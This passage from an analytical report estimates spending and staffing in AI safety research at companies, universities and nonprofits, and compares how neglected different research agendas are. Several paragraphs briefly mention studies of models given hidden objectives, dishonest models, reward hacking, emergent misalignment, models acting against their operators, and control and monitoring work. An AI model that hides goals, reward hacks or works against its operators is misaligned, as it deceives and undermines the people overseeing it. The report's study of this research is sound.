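The multiplier of 2 accounts for the costs of employing someone beyond their salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30%, and office space, travel, events and computing add more. McAleese chose 2 as a rule of thumb after looking at the ratio of total spending to wages in the tax returns of two nonprofits. The ratio was 1.6 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 at Redwood Research.

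He applied the formula to four companies in 2023. All the inputs in the table below are his estimates.

| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| Conjecture, a start-up | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

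McAleese entered the ranges into Guesstimate, a tool that repeatedly draws random values from each range and calculates the total. The result was $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. Multiplying the midpoints instead gives $33 million.

The tool's range is probably too narrow, because a high draw for one company usually offsets a low draw for another. The real errors are likely to go in the same direction. The same multiplier applies to every company, and someone who is too strict about who counts as a safety researcher at OpenAI will probably be too strict at DeepMind too. If all four companies were at the bottom of their ranges, the total would be about $12 million, and if all were at the top, about $73 million.

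McAleese described his figure as the cost of funding the same teams if they were nonprofits. But he used company salaries, and nonprofits probably pay less, so the figure is closer to what the companies spend than to what nonprofits would spend on the same work.

### The formula with 2025 staff

The table below updates the estimate with McAleese's later headcount from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It doubles his 2023 salaries for every company, including Anthropic, for which he had used a slightly lower multiplier. He gave no salary for Meta, so the table uses OpenAI's.

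| Company | Safety staff, 2025 | Salary | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | $360,000 | $28.8 million |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | $200,000 | $12.0 million |
| OpenAI | 15 | $290,000 | $8.7 million |
| Conjecture | 10 | $150,000 | $3.0 million |
| Meta | 5 | $290,000 | $2.9 million |
| **Total** | **100** | | **$55.4 million** |

Spending rises by about 70% from 2023, almost entirely because of more staff, and Anthropic accounts for just over half of it. The ten other companies on McAleese's list have 63 people. At Conjecture's cost per person, they would add $19 million, for a total of $74 million, excluding company grant schemes.

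Using MIRI's ratio instead of 2 lowers the five companies' total to $44 million, and using Redwood's raises it to $91 million. The salaries are also out of date, and gross salary normally excludes shares, which can be worth a great deal at a company whose value is rising fast. If pay per person is now twice McAleese's figure, the five companies spend $111 million.

### Adding the cost of computing

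McAleese thought his 2023 figure was probably too low because a company such as OpenAI must spend far more on computing than a nonprofit like Redwood. The estimate should therefore list computing separately, but the multiplier already includes some of it, so adding the full cost of computing to the totals above would count part of it twice.

One way to separate computing from other costs is to compare the two nonprofits. MIRI worked mostly on mathematical theory, which needs little computing, while Redwood runs experiments on language models. MIRI's ratio of 1.6 is therefore a reasonable multiplier for everything except computing. If computing accounted for the whole difference between the two ratios, Redwood would spend 1.7 times its wage bill on it. At the five companies' average salary of $277,000, that would be about $470,000 per researcher per year.

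Redwood's real figure is probably lower, since it has other costs that MIRI didn't. But researchers at a large company can run experiments on much bigger models. The low estimates below assume $100,000 of computing per person and McAleese's 2023 salaries. The high estimates assume $1 million of computing per person and salaries twice as high. Both use the 1.6 multiplier, and all these assumptions are guesses.

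| Whose staff count | People | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's, for five companies | 100 | $54 million | $189 million |
| Half of Glass.ai's, for four companies | 187 | $101 million | $352 million |
| All of Glass.ai's | 373 | $203 million | $704 million |

The highest figure is 13 times the lowest, whereas the top of McAleese's 2023 range was less than three times the bottom. Uncertainty about staff numbers can change the total by a factor of about three and a half, and so can uncertainty about pay and computing combined. The largest private donors gave about $492 million in 2025, so companies may have spent anywhere from a ninth as much to considerably more than those donors.

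Outsiders can't narrow the range much because they don't know what share of a company's computing goes to safety experiments. The company might not know precisely either, since it can use the same computers for both safety and its product.

### What companies have promised

The best-known promise about safety's share concerned computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years.

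The wording allowed very different amounts. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year and the team received a fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of the four years, its share of the company's computing would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, or about 5% of the four-year total. If the 20% meant a fifth of a single year's capacity spread over the four years, the team would receive just over 1% of that total.

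OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. An estimate that counted the pledge as spending would have been far too high.

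In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent academics called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Whether a company meets that target would depend heavily on what counts as safety spending. If all training on human feedback counts, a company could report a high share without changing what it does.

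The Future of Life Institute found in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. It also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' conduct, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The pause pledges weren't about budgets, but a promise of computing power is at least as easy to abandon, since outsiders can't see how a company allocates its chips.

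None of the index's 37 indicators measures safety spending. Glass.ai counted staff at four companies, including xAI, where the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Outside observers can therefore disagree even about whether a company has a safety team.

### Comparing safety salaries with data centres

The cost of companies' safety teams is a tiny percentage of their investment in data centres. People can use this percentage to argue that companies spend little on safety, but it compares two different kinds of spending.

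Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre and spends $50 million a year on safety staff. Dividing the staff spending by the full price of the data centre gives 0.5%. But the data centre will last several years. If its price is spread over five, it comes to $2 billion a year, and the ratio rises to 2.5%.

Most of the machines may also be serving customers rather than doing research. Suppose 40% of the capacity goes to research, at a cost of $800 million a year, and research staff cost another $400 million, for a research budget of $1.2 billion. If the safety team uses 5% of the research computing, or $40 million, safety research costs $90 million in total. That is 7.5% of the research budget, 15 times the first figure.

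These numbers are invented, and a real company's share could be lower. The comparison with data centres is unfair mainly because the safety figure excludes computing, while the data centre figure is almost all computing. It also makes a company that builds more data centres to serve more customers seem to care less about safety, even if its research budget hasn't changed.

Measuring safety researchers as a share of staff avoids some of these problems but has its own. The midpoints of McAleese's 2023 ranges put about 15% of Anthropic's 164 employees in safety research, compared with about 1% at OpenAI and DeepMind. His 2025 figure of 40 safety researchers is at most 4% of Anthropic's staff, since the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. Anthropic's safety team grew over those two years, but its share of staff fell because the company hired many more people for other work, including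 sales and customer support.

### What universities spend

McAleese's estimate for universities is much lower and much less certain than his estimate for companies. His best guess was $1 million a year, with bounds of $220,000 and $64 million. Adding the National Science Foundation's programme brought the 2023 figure to $11 million.

His figure is so low partly because he counted spending by who funded it. He believed that donors such as Open Philanthropy paid for most of the university groups he knew of, including Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so he left those groups out. The $1 million covers only research that universities and governments pay for themselves.

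An estimate of $1 million a year worldwide looks too small even if it covers only doctoral students. The National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships cost about $98 million a year and support about 2,000 students, or $49,000 each. In Britain, UK Research and Innovation put £117 million (about $150 million) into doctoral centres for AI, which should train at least 500 students for four years each, or at most $75,000 per student per year. At those rates, $1 million would pay for 13 to 20 doctoral students for a year.

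The British centres alone could account for more. Their subjects include "responsible and trustworthy AI" alongside health, defence, farming and other uses of AI. If one student in ten worked on safety in the narrow sense, those 50 students would cost nearly $4 million a year.

Counting by who does the research also gives a higher figure. McAleese's 2025 headcount includes 131 people in universities. If each cost as little as a doctoral student, the total would be $6–10 million a year, but many are professors or other senior researchers, who cost more. These figures exclude academics who work on related problems without calling their work AI safety.

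### Leech's argument that the academic contribution is large

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that academics contribute a great deal to the field. He was responding to claims that only about a hundred people in the world worked on AI safety. He thought such figures counted only people connected with effective altruism and missed researchers who worked on similar problems for other reasons.

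His two main examples were robustness and transparency. Robustness is a safety problem, but also a practical one for anyone whose system breaks down on noisy data. Transparency, or finding out what a system has learned, was already a fashionable academic subject, and it was central to six of the 11 proposals for aligning very advanced AI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

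Leech then estimated the size of this work in three steps. He first estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Next he estimated the share of their work that helps with long-term safety:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make present systems safe. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps present safety, and SL is the share of present safety work that also helps to control very advanced systems. Finally, he discounted the result by 80%, because he assumed that related academic work was worth a fifth as much per unit as work aimed directly at advanced AI.

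The formula is easier to understand as SL × (S + C × CS), where SL multiplies everything else. If we can learn nothing about advanced systems from work on present ones, SL is zero and so is the academic contribution, however many academics there are.

Leech entered his own guesses in a Guesstimate model and urged readers to replace them with theirs. Suppose, for example, that S is 3%, which is about the share of AI articles that ETO classes as safety research under its broad definition. Suppose also that 90% of AI research aims at capabilities, that 5% of this also helps present safety, and that 20% of present safety work carries over to advanced systems. The relevant share is then 20% × (3% + 4.5%) = 1.5%. Capabilities research contributes more than safety research in this example because there is so much more of it.

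With 93,500 academics, the midpoint of Leech's range, 1.5% is equivalent to about 1,400 people, or 280 after the 80% discount. Leech concluded that academics contributed at least on the same order as the people working directly on the problem. He also warned that his model's average results were "not to be trusted" because the range was so wide.

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) estimated the number of technical safety researchers in three ways. A database of organisations gave an average of 196 full-time equivalents, and McAleese's 2022 list gave 267. Leech's method, adjusted to leave out indirect work, gave 580, with a range from 125 to 1,848. The post took the geometric mean of the three and added people in governance, for a total of about 400. Leaving out Leech's method lowers that total to about 340.

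### When universities overtake nonprofits

Leech compared academia with what he called "EA safety", a group that covered nonprofits and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. To avoid double counting, he also included university researchers who were already part of that community, and thought they might make up a third of the group.

A comparison between sectors has to include those researchers in the university total. McAleese's 2025 list has 131 of them and 259 people at nonprofits, so universities overtake nonprofits if related academic work is worth more than 128 full-time researchers. The table below adds the 131 to the discounted value of related work, based on 93,500 academics.

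| Share of academic AI work that is relevant | 50% discount | 80% discount | 90% discount | 95% discount | 98% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | **271** | 187 | 159 | 145 | 137 |
| 1% | **599** | **318** | 225 | 178 | 150 |
| 3% | **1,534** | **692** | **412** | **271** | 187 |

The figures in bold are higher than the nonprofits' 259. At Leech's discount of 80%, universities have a higher figure than nonprofits if more than about 0.7% of academic AI work is relevant. If 3% is relevant, their figure is higher at any discount up to 95%.

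Leech counted people, not full-time equivalents, and academics also teach. If they spend 40% of their time on research, the 0.7% becomes 1.7%. But his headcount dates from 2020 and the nonprofits' figure from 2025, and correcting for the large growth in AI research between those years would lower the percentage.

The line between direct and related work is unclear even in McAleese's list. His largest university entry, with 20 people, is the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Leech had used it as his example of related work because it studied many of the right topics without mentioning alignment or very advanced AI. Counting those 20 people as related researchers, at an 80% discount, would reduce the 131 to 115.

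The 80% discount is useful for comparing how useful the work is, but not for estimating budgets, because a university pays a researcher's full salary whether or not the results help with advanced AI. If 1% of the 93,500 academics' work is relevant and each costs as much as a doctoral student, universities spend $46–70 million a year on it. McAleese's upper bound of $64 million falls within that range. Applying the discount would give $9–14 million, which would measure the work's value in dollars rather than the amount spent on it.

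### Whether the discount is large enough

Most readers who objected to Leech's estimate accepted that academia was large but thought he had overvalued its work. One argued that alignment "probably requires really focused attention" and that people trying to solve another problem would seldom help with the hardest parts. He guessed that researchers working directly on safety did about 70% of the useful work. If Leech's 80% discount makes the two groups' contributions equal, a 70–30 split implies a discount of about 91%. In the table above, that discount would put universities behind nonprofits if 1% of academic work is relevant, but not if 3% is.

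The same reader found evidence for a larger discount in Leech's own examples. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. He had also named two pieces of work from the safety community in 2019 alone that he thought were more significant than any of the nine. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he happened to know. That is a fair defence of the list, but it leaves little evidence for or against the discount. He also admitted that he would have preferred to measure output rather than count people.

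Another reader suggested that the researcher's motive matters. Someone who studies a relevant topic without knowing about the risks may choose slightly different questions, and the work could lose anywhere from 10% to 98% of its value, which spans almost the whole range in the table. If the loss is large, persuading academics who already work on related topics to aim at the right questions could be worth far more than training new people.

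A reader who had worked on deploying AI in hospitals estimated that more than 90% of explainability research did little to reveal how models work, because its purpose was to make users trust them. He cited studies showing that popular explainability methods don't help people predict what a model will do. An 80% discount may therefore be too small for this topic. The same reader thought Leech had overlooked the work of companies, which have to solve robustness problems before they can sell anything. Leech agreed that industry would be important, although it published only about a tenth as much research as academia.

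Benjamin Todd questioned the importance of the numbers, not their accuracy, because almost every problem benefits from research in neighbouring fields. In a passage quoted under *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, 80,000 Hours gave the example of ageing, where biomedical research as a whole has probably made more progress than the small field that studies it directly. If indirect help is equally common everywhere, counting it doesn't make AI safety less neglected than other problems. Leech accepted this, but thought the absolute number still mattered to people in the field, who need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them.

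A count of safety work leaves out that related research can also make AI more capable. One reader argued that nearly all the safety community's work helps safety more than capabilities, while most academic AI research is neutral or helps capabilities more. Leech's formula makes this problem worse because it gives credit to capabilities research that happens to help safety but subtracts nothing for its other effects.

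In reply, Leech quoted the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, who used the example of a robot that cleans houses. If its designers reward it only for removing dust, it may throw away dusty valuables or tear open a cushion to reach the dust inside. They can't sell it until they find a better way to give it goals, so they have a commercial reason to solve a small alignment problem. Leech also warned that a method good enough for a cleaning robot may fail on a much more capable system, and that it may speed up the development of that system by making the robot useful.

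The value of academic work may also depend on access to the newest models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on these models, and that their work seems less relevant without them. This could be a reason for a larger discount for universities, particularly in subjects that require the newest systems. But access also varies within companies, according to the article, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. A discount for poor access would therefore also have to apply to part of the company headcount.

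## Which agendas the counts show as neglected

The most detailed survey arranged by agenda is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third and latest edition of a yearly series. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into roughly 70 agendas. Gavin Leech, who made the estimate of the academic contribution, co-wrote it.

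Most entries describe the agenda, explain how it is supposed to reduce risk, and name some of the people working on it. Many also name critics and funders, estimate the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), and list selected publications, which the survey calls outputs. The team members spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects.

Arb Research collected over 3,000 links to find the outputs. The sources included arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, posts on two forums, and a year of Twitter posts. A language model filtered the links, and people then checked and sorted them. The survey therefore includes the blog posts and preprints that the AI Safety Research Tracker leaves out, but it favours people who are already well known in the field.

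The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows about 20% a year, which would have added only about 60 links. Most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search, so a change in an agenda's outputs between editions is weak evidence of how much the agenda grew.

The staff estimates are wide ranges, such as 5–50 FTEs for control. They also overlap, because a person or paper can appear under several agendas. One OpenAI paper appears in four places. The ranges for the 14 interpretability agendas add up to 384–934 people, and the upper figure exceeds the 604 that McAleese counted in all technical safety research.

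Arb Research names funders but rarely gives amounts, though the names suggest which sector funds what. Most of the industry funds the training of models to behave as people want, and the large companies fund safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund research on monitoring a model's written reasoning. The funders of AI systems with mathematical guarantees are mostly foundations and public bodies, including Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

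The survey also had some errors when it came out. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, reported that a language model seemed to have made up the titles of its three listed outputs, although the links worked. The survey's counts are best treated as approximate.

### Six agendas in four counts

The table below compares six agendas. The company papers are those Delaney and colleagues found from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The conference papers come from the Tracker, and the staff figures are category totals from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, excluding closed organisations. The last column gives the number of outputs Arb Research lists.

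| Agenda | Company papers, January 2022–July 2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Staff, 2025 (FTEs) | Listed outputs, year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 | 657 | 122 | 202 |
| Training on human feedback | 31 | 457 | no category | 18 |
| Model organisms | 1 | 5 | no category | 17 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 | 11 | 24 |
| Control | 0 | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| Agent foundations | no category | 27 | 8 | 10 |

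The categories match only roughly. The company figure for human feedback includes research on supervising systems whose work people struggle to evaluate. The Tracker counts that research separately (164 papers), and Arb Research spreads it over several agendas. For model organisms, the last column uses the closest agenda in the survey, "emergent misalignment", in which researchers train a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as giving harmful advice, and study why it then behaves badly in other ways.

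The staff column has a different problem, because McAleese put each organisation in a single category. All 40 of the Anthropic staff he lists count towards interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at the company, only one of them called interpretability. Without Anthropic, interpretability has 82 people. The 50 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute count towards evaluations and DeepMind's 30 towards miscellaneous research, so the figure of 11 for control includes none of their staff who work on it.

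Training on human feedback has no staff category, but it may employ more people than any other agenda. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people work on it "in some sense", mostly in the company teams that turn newly trained models into products. Counting them all as safety researchers could nearly double McAleese's total for the technical field. Yet the survey lists only 18 outputs for human feedback, fewer than for control, which has at most a tenth as many people. The survey's output lists are selective, and they are a poor guide to effort when most of the work goes into products.

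Control and model organisms look much smaller at conferences than elsewhere. The three conferences accepted 73 interpretability papers for each paper on control and 131 for each on model organisms. In Arb Research's lists, the ratios are about nine to one and 12 to one. The ratio for multi-agent safety varies less, with interpretability between eight and 15 times as large in conference papers, staff and listed outputs.

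How neglected agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, appears depends more on where the boundaries between agendas are drawn. Interpretability is 15 to 24 times as large as agent foundations on those three measures. But Arb Research lists eight other theoretical agendas separately, including one that McAleese counts as agent foundations. All nine together have 65 outputs, about a third as many as interpretability.

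### What companies have published since July 2024

In 2024 Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to take up model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and thought progress in these areas might be slow without outside money or effort. Later publications provide a rough test of this prediction.

Arb Research lists 48 outputs for the same three companies in the year to November 2025. Delaney and colleagues counted papers, while Arb's list includes blog posts, company policies and at least one post by an outsider. Neither covers August to November 2024 or anything since Arb's survey closed. Comparing them can show whether companies have taken up a subject, but not how fast their work on it has grown.

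The prediction failed for model organisms. At least four company studies from that year clearly fit the description. In one, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could discover it. In another, it built dishonest models for testing lie detectors. A third Anthropic study found that training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more likely to reward hack. In a fourth, OpenAI examined the internals of models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training.

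That makes four studies in one year, compared with one in the previous 31 months. Delaney and colleagues defined the category more loosely, as simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour that researchers can use to test safety techniques. Under their definition, up to three more studies would count, including one in which Anthropic tested whether models would act against the organisation using them.

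Anthropic produced three of the four, an exception that Delaney and colleagues had allowed for. OpenAI's study is stronger evidence against the prediction. It followed work by outside researchers, including the nonprofit Truthful AI, on a subject that Arb Research says Coefficient Giving funded with more than $1 million. Delaney and colleagues hoped that outside money would help start such work, and here it may have, but they expected companies to take an interest later than they did.

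The prediction has held better for multi-agent safety. None of DeepMind's 14 listed outputs is about it, and none of its seven listed safety teams specialises in it. None of the main researchers Arb Research names for its two agendas on aligning several AI systems at once appears in its lists of safety staff at the three companies. DeepMind does help fund other people's work on the subject, as do Coefficient Giving and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Meta, which the 2024 study left out, published a paper on training two AI agents to work together on safety.

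Safety by design is also still mainly the work of people outside the three companies. Its nearest equivalent in the survey is a group of three agendas called "safety by construction", which has 13 outputs. Those named include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, nonprofits such as LawZero, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but nobody from the companies' safety teams. This roughly fits the argument by Delaney and colleagues that governments and philanthropists would have to support such work.

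They also correctly predicted modest growth in control. By late 2025, Arb Research listed control teams at Anthropic and DeepMind, and listed OpenAI among the organisations working on control.

### When a low count shows neglect

An agenda is neglected if it receives less work than it deserves. A count can measure only the amount of work, and it may do that badly. For example, Arb Research names five organisations that work on control: Redwood Research, the AI Security Institute and the three leading companies. But control has only nine conference papers, which makes it look almost abandoned.

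Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving alone is worth over $35 million a year. At the $350,000 per employee that IFP assumes for American government staff, that would pay for about 100 people, ten times as many as McAleese counted at Redwood in 2025. Some of the money will go on computing and other costs, but you couldn't infer the size of the grant from nine papers.

Much of the difference comes from where people publish. The survey's 22 outputs on control include forum posts, a software package and a British grant programme. Seven have "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) in the title, and some of these are not mainly about control. Without these seven, the software and the grant programme, about a dozen outputs remain from one year, still more than the three conferences accepted on the subject in eight years.

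The counts also depend on labeling, because the Tracker gives each paper only one label. Counting all 53 papers in its separate monitoring category as control would raise control from nine papers to 62. Adding the 34 papers on scheming and deception to model organisms would raise that category from five to 39. Not all of these papers belong in control or model organisms, but moving a few would change such small categories a lot. Large categories are much less sensitive. Interpretability would still have over 600 papers if it lost 50.

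Secrecy probably affects the large categories more than the small ones. Companies have the most to gain from training on human feedback, so the true gap between it and the small agendas is probably wider than the gap in published papers. Secrecy could also hide a good deal of work on multi-agent safety, in which companies have a growing commercial interest. Most counts also miss some public work. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, which can run to 60 pages.

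An agenda can also have a low count because it is new. Emergent misalignment did not exist as an agenda when Delaney and colleagues made their count, and a year later it had 17 outputs. Newness is a weaker explanation for a low total in the Tracker, because 91% of its safety papers date from 2024 or later. An agenda already active in 2024 could therefore appear in most of the data, though a paper can take about a year to reach a conference.

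Some agendas need few people or little money. Agent foundations is mostly mathematics, so it will always look small in a count of spending. One agenda in the survey, which studies how the brain produces social instincts in order to apply the results to AI, has an estimated one to five people and is largely one researcher's programme. Whether such an agenda is neglected depends on whether more people could usefully join. A large grant may achieve little if the problems need rare skills or long training. Failed funding applications from qualified people are much better evidence of neglect than a low headcount.

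Finally, an agenda may have few researchers because people considered it and decided against it. In McAleese's list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ten people working on agent foundations, and the groups that remain have eight in total. The institute ended its technical work in 2024 and now appears among the advocacy groups. A funder could see its departure as an opening, or as a warning from the organisation with the longest experience of the subject. The institute may also have left because it thought there was too little time to finish the work, which would not mean that the ideas were bad.

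High counts can also mislead, because papers keep appearing after researchers have changed their minds about an approach. The interpretability agenda with the most outputs (44) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate concepts. In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with these tools and gave them lower priority. A funder who saw only the 44 outputs might conclude that the agenda was thriving. If the count later fell, a funder might mistake a deliberate decision to do less of this work for neglect.

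Delaney and colleagues wrote that their paper could not identify good funding opportunities on its own, because a funder should also ask how promising the research is, whether it has other benefits, whether it could do harm, and whether the funder is well placed to support it. They added that funders should often back projects that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, so doubts about an agenda are not enough to rule out funding it.

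A low count is stronger evidence of neglect when several counts with different weaknesses agree, companies have little reason to do the work privately, and informed people think the agenda worth pursuing. By these tests, multi-agent safety has the strongest case of the six agendas. It is small in all four columns, and the leading companies seem to have published little on it since, although their growing commercial interest may give them reason to work on it privately. Safety by design also does well on the first two tests, but the survey lists several critics. Agent foundations is small and shrinking, but its promise is disputed. The case for model organisms was stronger in 2024 than it is now, and the case for control depends mostly on a conference count that misses most of the work.

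### Two lists of gaps

Strauss and colleagues list different neglected subjects, which concern products in use and include flattery by chatbots and errors in medicine. None of these is among the approaches that Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect, mainly because the two groups defined safety research differently.

Delaney and colleagues excluded research on reducing the risks of systems already released, technical work that supports regulation, and work on the wider setting in which AI operates, such as defending computer networks. A study of how a chatbot affects lonely people after its release would therefore not be counted in any of their 11 categories.

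The other sources in the table of six agendas have similar limits. Arb Research considers only large-scale unintended effects of future systems, and leaves out misuse, policy and indirect risks. The Tracker classifies fairness and false statements outside safety. Even if many papers existed on the subjects that worry Strauss and colleagues, all four columns would show few or none on most of those subjects, so the columns are not independent evidence for either list.

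The definition used by Strauss and colleagues has the opposite effect because it includes research on deployment. But their eight categories put deception under alignment, together with ordinary work on making models follow instructions. A paper on a model organism, such as a model deliberately made deceptive, would add to one of the largest categories in company research. The counts therefore could not show model organisms as neglected, and more work on them would strengthen the impression that companies concentrate too much on alignment.

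The totals don't show which gap is larger. Strauss and colleagues found about 280 papers on their eight high-stakes areas at eleven institutions in just over five years, while the Tracker found 59 on model organisms, multi-agent safety and control combined at three conferences in eight years. The first count includes many papers unrelated to safety, and the second uses a narrow definition. The 280 papers also cover subjects as large as medicine and finance, where far more people might need the results.

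The disagreement is mostly about how much work each subject deserves. Someone who expects AI systems to become hard to control within a few years could accept every number from Strauss and colleagues and still find the count of five papers on model organisms more alarming than the count of 22 on flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour. Others could accept all of Delaney and colleagues' numbers and still prefer to fund studies of chatbot users, because they think that outcome unlikely or see people being harmed now.

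Some subjects belong on both lists. Arb Research's narrow definition includes a DeepMind paper on how to stop models from flattering users and from complying with attempts to bypass their safeguards. Delaney and colleagues identify multi-agent safety as a gap, and Strauss and colleagues use it as one of their eight categories. Its risks arise partly from products that companies already sell. A funder who is unsure which definition to adopt could start with this kind of research, since its value depends less on that choice.
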